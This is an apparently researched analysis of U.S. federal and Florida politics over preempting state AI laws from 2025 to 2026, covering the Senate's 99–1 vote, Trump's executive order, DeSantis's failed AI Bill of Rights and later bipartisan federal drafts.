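The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* interpreted the same words more favorably, arguing that the earlier text already exempted general laws and the amendment only named some of them. But R Street acknowledged that critics were still debating the closing language, and Arnold and Bullock seem to have the stronger argument. If the named laws were exempt regardless of their effect on AI, the burden test would have served no purpose. Even a mistaken challenge could have tied up a state law in court for much of the five years.

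On 30 June a coalition of over 130 organizations wrote to the Senate that the changes would "actually endanger" the laws they were supposed to protect. Cantwell warned of the effect on thousands of pending lawsuits against social media companies, because states, school districts and parents would have to prove that the laws they relied on were not too burdensome. Axios (2025) also described the burden of proof as falling on states. The amendment does not say who bears that burden, so the parties would have had to litigate that question too.

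Blackburn withdrew from the deal that night. In a statement to MeriTalk, she said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". She added that Congress should not block the states until it had passed preemptive laws such as the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy framework, so she, too, was willing to let federal law override state law.

### The vote on 1 July

Early on Tuesday 1 July, during an all-night session of votes on the budget bill, Cruz told the Senate that the compromise "would have passed easily" if the other side had not backed out, and that Trump had called it a "terrific agreement". He then withdrew the compromise. Saying that many of his colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter", he suggested that the Senate adopt Blackburn's rival amendment by voice vote, which would have left no record of how each senator voted.

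Blackburn's amendment read, in full, "Strike section 40012." She introduced it with Cantwell, and the Congressional Record (2025) lists Amy Klobuchar, Lisa Murkowski and Andy Kim as later cosponsors. Inside Privacy also lists Ed Markey and Susan Collins among the senators who offered it. "This body has proven that they cannot legislate on emerging technology", Blackburn said, naming online privacy and AI imitations as subjects on which the states had acted and Congress had not. She then requested the recorded vote that produced the 99–1 tally.

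Both of Florida's senators, Ashley Moody and Rick Scott, voted to strike the section. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against striking it. The Washington Times (2025) reported that he had already announced he would oppose the whole bill, so it is very unlikely that he voted out of loyalty to it.

The Senate was far less hostile to the moratorium than the 99–1 vote suggests. Cruz voted to strike his own provision, as did Mike Rounds, who had said that local control of AI was not workable. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) noted that the White House's technology advisers had backed the pause and that Microsoft and Meta had made it their top priority. Nothing suggests that any of these supporters changed their minds overnight. Brett Guthrie, whose House committee had written the original text, said afterwards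 that "we're still gonna work it".

A better guide is how the vote would have gone if every senator had voted on the merits. An amendment to strike fails on a tie, as one on school vouchers did that same night at 50–50, so the 47 senators on the Democratic side needed four Republicans. The Markup (2025) attributed the moratorium's defeat to united Democrats and a "handful" of Republicans. Blackburn and Josh Hawley of Missouri had come out against it before the final weekend, and Murkowski and Collins supported the amendment to strike by the end. Those four would have brought the total to 51, the minimum needed, but Murkowski and Collins might not have voted the same way if the deal had held.

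The five-year version might well have passed if Blackburn had stayed on Cruz's side. Cruz had an obvious interest in saying so, but Andrews also reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that it had momentum until she pulled out. The ten-year version was still in the bill when Cruz withdrew the compromise. He could have asked his colleagues to defend it but didn't, presumably because he expected to lose.

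The Senate passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act later that day by 51 votes to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie, and Trump signed it on 4 July.

### Evidence of DeSantis's influence

There is very little evidence that DeSantis affected the result. No senator mentioned him in the exchange before the vote. Blackburn described "our Governors", state legislators, attorneys general and members of the House as people who had raised concerns or whom the deal had failed to protect, but she named none of them. When Cruz listed the deal's opponents, he named China, California's governor Gavin Newsom, a teachers' union leader and several others on the left, but none of the Republican governors. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell credits the campaign's 17 governors, 40 attorneys general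 and outside groups from the Heritage Foundation to the Center for American Progress, but does not mention DeSantis.

Both Florida senators, including Moody, whom DeSantis had appointed in January, voted to remove the moratorium. But so did 97 others, including the senator who had championed it, so the Florida votes are not evidence that he persuaded either senator. DeSantis may have lobbied senators in private, and his public criticism may have made it slightly easier for other Republicans to object.

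The case for Tennessee's influence is much stronger. Skrmetti helped lead the first letter, and on 18 June he joined Blackburn and Cantwell at a virtual roundtable on the moratorium. Tennessee's governor, Bill Lee, signed Sanders's letter. The exceptions Blackburn negotiated covered the kind of law Skrmetti had said was at risk, and the deal collapsed when she decided those exceptions would not work. Marjorie Taylor Greene had a different kind of leverage. The bill had to return to the House, where she had threatened to vote against it if it still contained the moratorium. The House passed the final version 218–214.

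## DeSantis and later attempts to override state AI laws

Republicans in Congress tried again to override state AI laws in November 2025, less than five months after the Senate's 99–1 vote. At Trump's urging, they sought to use the defense bill. Congress passes one every year, so members often attach proposals that might not pass by themselves. The Byrd Rule does not apply to the defense bill, so supporters no longer had to connect AI policy to spending. But the bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so the plan depended on Democrats.

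Republican leaders left preemption out of the defense bill in early December. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called it "controversial" and said both sides were "kind of dug in", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. He suggested the White House was working on a compromise that might leave states some authority. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had also fought the moratorium, called the episode a "rushed attempt to sneak preemption through Congress".

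### The AI Bill of Rights

DeSantis said on 4 December that another ten-year ban on state AI laws would be an "overreach". He was speaking in The Villages, a retirement community in central Florida, where he also announced a proposal for regulating AI in the state, which he called an AI Bill of Rights.

Under the outline that WLRN published, parents would be able to read their children's conversations with chatbots. AI companies could not sell consumers' data, local governments could not sign contracts for Chinese AI tools, and lawyers would have to certify whether they had used AI to write a brief. DeSantis also wanted stronger protections against deepfakes. Local governments would be able to refuse data centers, developers could not build them in agricultural areas, and utilities could not charge other customers to subsidize them.

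Most of this concerned who may use a product, what a company may do with the data, and where it may put its buildings. Very little of it would have told a company how to build an AI model, so it would be largely unaffected by those later federal proposals that override only state rules on how companies develop AI.

DeSantis said he had discussed the plan with several senators, "some House members" and Florida Senate President Ben Albritton. He did not name Florida House Speaker Daniel Perez, whose support he would also need.

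### Trump's executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. DeSantis had already argued that an executive order could not preempt state laws and that only Congress could. He repeated the point four days after the signing, at a roundtable in Jupiter, Florida. According to Creative Loafing Tampa Bay, he said he was not concerned about the order because "it doesn't apply against the states directly".

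DeSantis was right on his main point that a president cannot cancel a state statute by signing an order, and this order did not try to. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws in court, and the commerce secretary to identify objectionable laws, including any that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs". It also directed two White House advisers to draft a federal statute that would preempt state AI laws, which would hardly have been necessary if the order could preempt them itself.

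Under the order, states with laws on the commerce secretary's list would also lose access to part of the federal broadband program, the same fund that Ted Cruz had tried to use in June. Federal agencies had to consider whether they could attach similar conditions to other grants. Because a state could lose funding for keeping its law, the order could still put pressure on Florida without applying to it "directly". The executive branch's authority to add such conditions to money that Congress has already granted is open to dispute.

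Besides Congress, federal agencies and courts can sometimes block state laws. An agency can preempt state law with its own regulations if Congress has given it the authority, and the order asked two agencies to look for ways to do this. Courts can strike down state laws under the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that bars states from discriminating against interstate commerce or burdening it excessively, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject.

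DeSantis doubted that his proposals would "even give rise to" such a lawsuit. If one came, he expected to win because Florida would be acting "within the confines of our 10th Amendment rights". The Tenth Amendment reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government. It would not help Florida much here, because the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce. Florida would have a better defense in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, the 2023 Supreme Court decision that allowed California to ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs even though nearly all of it came from other states. If that precedent protects Florida's chatbot rules, it also largely protects the California AI laws that DeSantis called "woke".

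He also had reason for confidence because the order said its proposed statute should not preempt state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure or the state's own purchases of AI, subjects that cover much of the AI Bill of Rights. But these exemptions limited only what the advisers could recommend to Congress. They did not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law or the White House from lobbying against one.

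### Defeat in the Florida House

Republican senators filed DeSantis's proposal as Senate Bill 482. Its main provisions would have required a parent's consent before a child could hold an account with a companion chatbot and given parents controls over the child's use. The bill would also have restricted government contracts for Chinese AI tools and restated protections against sexual images made with AI. The Florida Senate passed it in the regular session of early 2026, but the House never took it up.

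DeSantis then called a special session for the spring and put AI on the agenda. On 28 April the Senate passed the legislation again, almost unanimously. *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill* (Mitchell, 2026), an article in the conservative Daily Signal, reported that Perez had announced the House would deal only with redistricting. His stated reason was that nobody had filed bills on the governor's other topics before the session began. DeSantis called this "typical political shenanigans", but he also complained that no Republican in the House "could even be bothered to file a bill", which supported Perez's account. Jason Brodeur, who had filed the Senate version, said the bill was "probably dead" for the time being.

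The House's refusal has several explanations that are hard to separate. The Daily Signal had reported in February that the White House contacted Perez and his staff about opposing the bill. The White House had put similar pressure on legislators in Missouri, Tennessee and Utah over AI bills to protect children, which is hard to reconcile with the spirit of the exemption in Trump's order. But a source close to the House leadership said Perez already opposed the bill because he thought the federal government should lead on AI. Perez and DeSantis had also been quarrelling since early 2025 over immigration and the state budget.

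Leading the Future, a political fund that Mitchell ties to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, endorsed Perez in the week before the special session. The endorsement came too late to explain why the House had ignored the bill in the regular session, but it suggests that some of the technology industry's largest investors liked what Perez was doing.

The case for waiting for Congress to act is stronger than DeSantis acknowledged. His bill would have required a chatbot company to identify which users were children in Florida and build controls for their parents, and the company might then have had to build different controls for Georgia. A single national rule would avoid that, but Congress had not written the rule Perez was waiting for. Carson Good, a DeSantis appointee to the board that governs Florida's state universities, asked why Republican leaders had "so much trust in the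 federal government instead of Florida".

The defeat is awkward for DeSantis's argument about self-government. He had said that preemption would deny Floridians a vote on AI. Congress did not preempt state laws, and Florida's elected House, where his own party held a large majority, chose not to regulate AI the way he wanted. By his own standard, that result was legitimate, even if the White House helped bring it about.

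Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, a June Associated Press report, found that states were increasingly passing AI laws despite the order. Legislators had mostly given up on broad laws, such as those that hold developers responsible for biased systems, after governors vetoed or weakened them as too hard on the industry. They had turned to narrower rules on how chatbots interact with children, how employers use AI and what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe. Florida's bill about children and chatbots fits that pattern well, so the order alone can't explain why it failed.

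### Acting without a new law

On 1 June the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, a DeSantis ally and appointee, used his existing powers to sue OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He alleged that the company had marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), from the Florida Attorney General's Office, described the suit as a deceptive practices case. Uthmeier had also opened an investigation into whether ChatGPT helped the suspect in a shooting at Florida State University.

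The lawsuit gives some support to critics who had argued that existing law already covered AI's harms, since Florida was using that law against the best-known AI company. But a court could still reject the allegations. The failed bill would also have given parents some control before any harm occurred, which a lawsuit does not.

Waagmeester (2026) reports in *DeSantis administration moving to regulate AI from pre-K to Ph.D* that in August the state bodies overseeing public education, from pre-kindergarten to doctoral programs, were adopting their own policies on AI safety and classroom use. Such policies can govern a school's use of chatbots but not a teenager's use of them at home, which is how the cases DeSantis talked about most had begun.

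### Federal rules in exchange for preemption

In March 2026 the White House published the recommendations that Trump's order had called for. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, it asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and replace them with a light national standard, while leaving the states some authority. The phrase resembles the "undue or disproportionate burden" test that had helped end the compromise between Blackburn and Cruz, and it raises the same question of how a court would decide what is undue.

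A more detailed offer came on 4 June from Jay Obernolte, who had defended the moratorium in the House, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, ran to 269 pages. It would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use or deploy them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) set out what the companies would have to do in return:

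- Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, which the draft defined as foreseeable and material risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage.
- The plan would cover how the developer protects its models from theft, responds to serious safety incidents and deals with the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight.
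- A developer that broke the safety requirements could owe up to $1 million a day.

Trahan's office said the draft would override California's law on disclosing training data, which the moratorium would also have blocked. The draft would "federalize" California, New York and Illinois laws on the most advanced models, but state attorneys general could still enforce the federal standards.

Carson called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the states' minimum protections into a national maximum. On 16 June more than 200 state legislators, almost evenly split between the parties, asked Congress to remove it, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Some critics also thought the preemption would reach further than it seemed to. If Florida barred chatbots from sexual conversations with children, a company might have to retrain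 its model, and could then argue that the state was regulating development. The word "specifically" makes that argument harder, but a court would have to settle it.

A week after the draft came out, DeSantis commented on preemption, but not on the draft itself. He was responding to a Politico report that the White House and its allies in Congress had met to look for ways to revive preemption, possibly by attaching it to an online safety bill. In a post that the Washington Examiner carried in full, he called preemption without "a sensible federal framework" an amnesty and said that together with "a potential de facto bailout of OpenAI" it would be "bad policy and even worse politics".

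The House draft does not fit that description well, because it included a federal framework. It also would have taken away very little of the state authority that DeSantis had tried to use. The table compares his December 2025 proposals with the exemptions in Trump's order and the scope of the draft.

| DeSantis's proposal | Would Trump's order have exempted it from the statute it requested? | Would the June 2026 draft have overridden it? |
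|---|---|---|
| Parents' access to children's chatbot conversations | Yes, as child safety | Probably not, since it concerns use |
| Local power to refuse data centers | Yes, as data center infrastructure | Probably not |
| No government contracts for Chinese AI tools | Probably, as government procurement | No |
| No sale of consumers' data by AI companies | Not named | Probably not, unless a court treated it as a rule about training |
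| Stronger protections against deepfakes | Only where they protect children | Probably not |
| Lawyers' certification of AI use | Not named | No |

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed their plan further in July. Their FRONTIER Act would set one national standard for "transparency, auditing, and reporting of catastrophic risk", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The largest developers would have to accept independent audits and report serious incidents. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on auditing AI, praised the bill's "narrower preemption" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, was among the sponsors of both versions.

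### Would DeSantis accept a federal law?

DeSantis's statements suggest that he might accept federal preemption of state AI laws if it came with a federal framework. In December 2025, he conceded that Congress could preempt the states by statute but objected to its doing so without such a framework. He repeated that objection in June 2026. If he opposed all preemption, he would have no reason to keep adding that condition.

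But he never defined "sensible". He has also talked about Florida's "rights" as if they should hold regardless of what Congress puts in their place. The two positions are compatible if he thinks Congress may set national rules for AI developers while the states keep their authority over children, consumers and land. The FRONTIER Act comes fairly close to that arrangement. He does not appear to have said publicly whether he supports it, so this reading is an inference from his general statements.

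A remark DeSantis made in September suggests that much could depend on who writes the rules. *DeSantis Comments on Suggestion of Democrat AI Oversight* (Jacob B., 2026), a post on the conservative site Twitchy, describes him as criticizing Democrats' plans for overseeing AI. A partisan site's summary is weak evidence, but it is consistent with his June post, since a politician can want a federal framework and still reject the other party's proposals.

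### September to December 2026

DeSantis moved no closer to the White House's position on AI in the autumn. On 18 September, after Trump had posted that he was the only "guardrail" needed, DeSantis still wanted controls on AI (Turner, 2026, *Trump says he's the only 'guardrail' needed for AI data centers*). In early October, Altman said that AI's benefits were worth accepting some risks (Sorace and Compton, 2026, *Sam Altman says world should accept some risks for AI benefits*). DeSantis attacked him for suggesting that the world should accept "some bad things happening", a phrase in the headline of Turner (2026), *DeSantis blasts Sam Altman*. The state was by then suing Altman over harms of this sort, so DeSantis had a legal as well as a political interest in the remark.

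The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on the day its sponsors introduced it and was still there in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Late that month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

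They would then face a Congress controlled by Democrats, who won both chambers in November. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expected the result to leave the patchwork of state laws in place for now, but thought it might lead to a federal standard. Axios had predicted in June that if Democrats took the House, their own framework would probably replace the Obernolte–Trahan deal as the basis for a federal law.

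DeSantis's term as governor ends in January. A Republican operative told Mitchell in April that DeSantis could wait until November, when Perez would no longer be speaker, and call another special session, but he does not seem to have won passage of the AI Bill of Rights by early December. Any federal framework that Congress passes after he leaves office will need votes from the party whose oversight plans he criticized in September.
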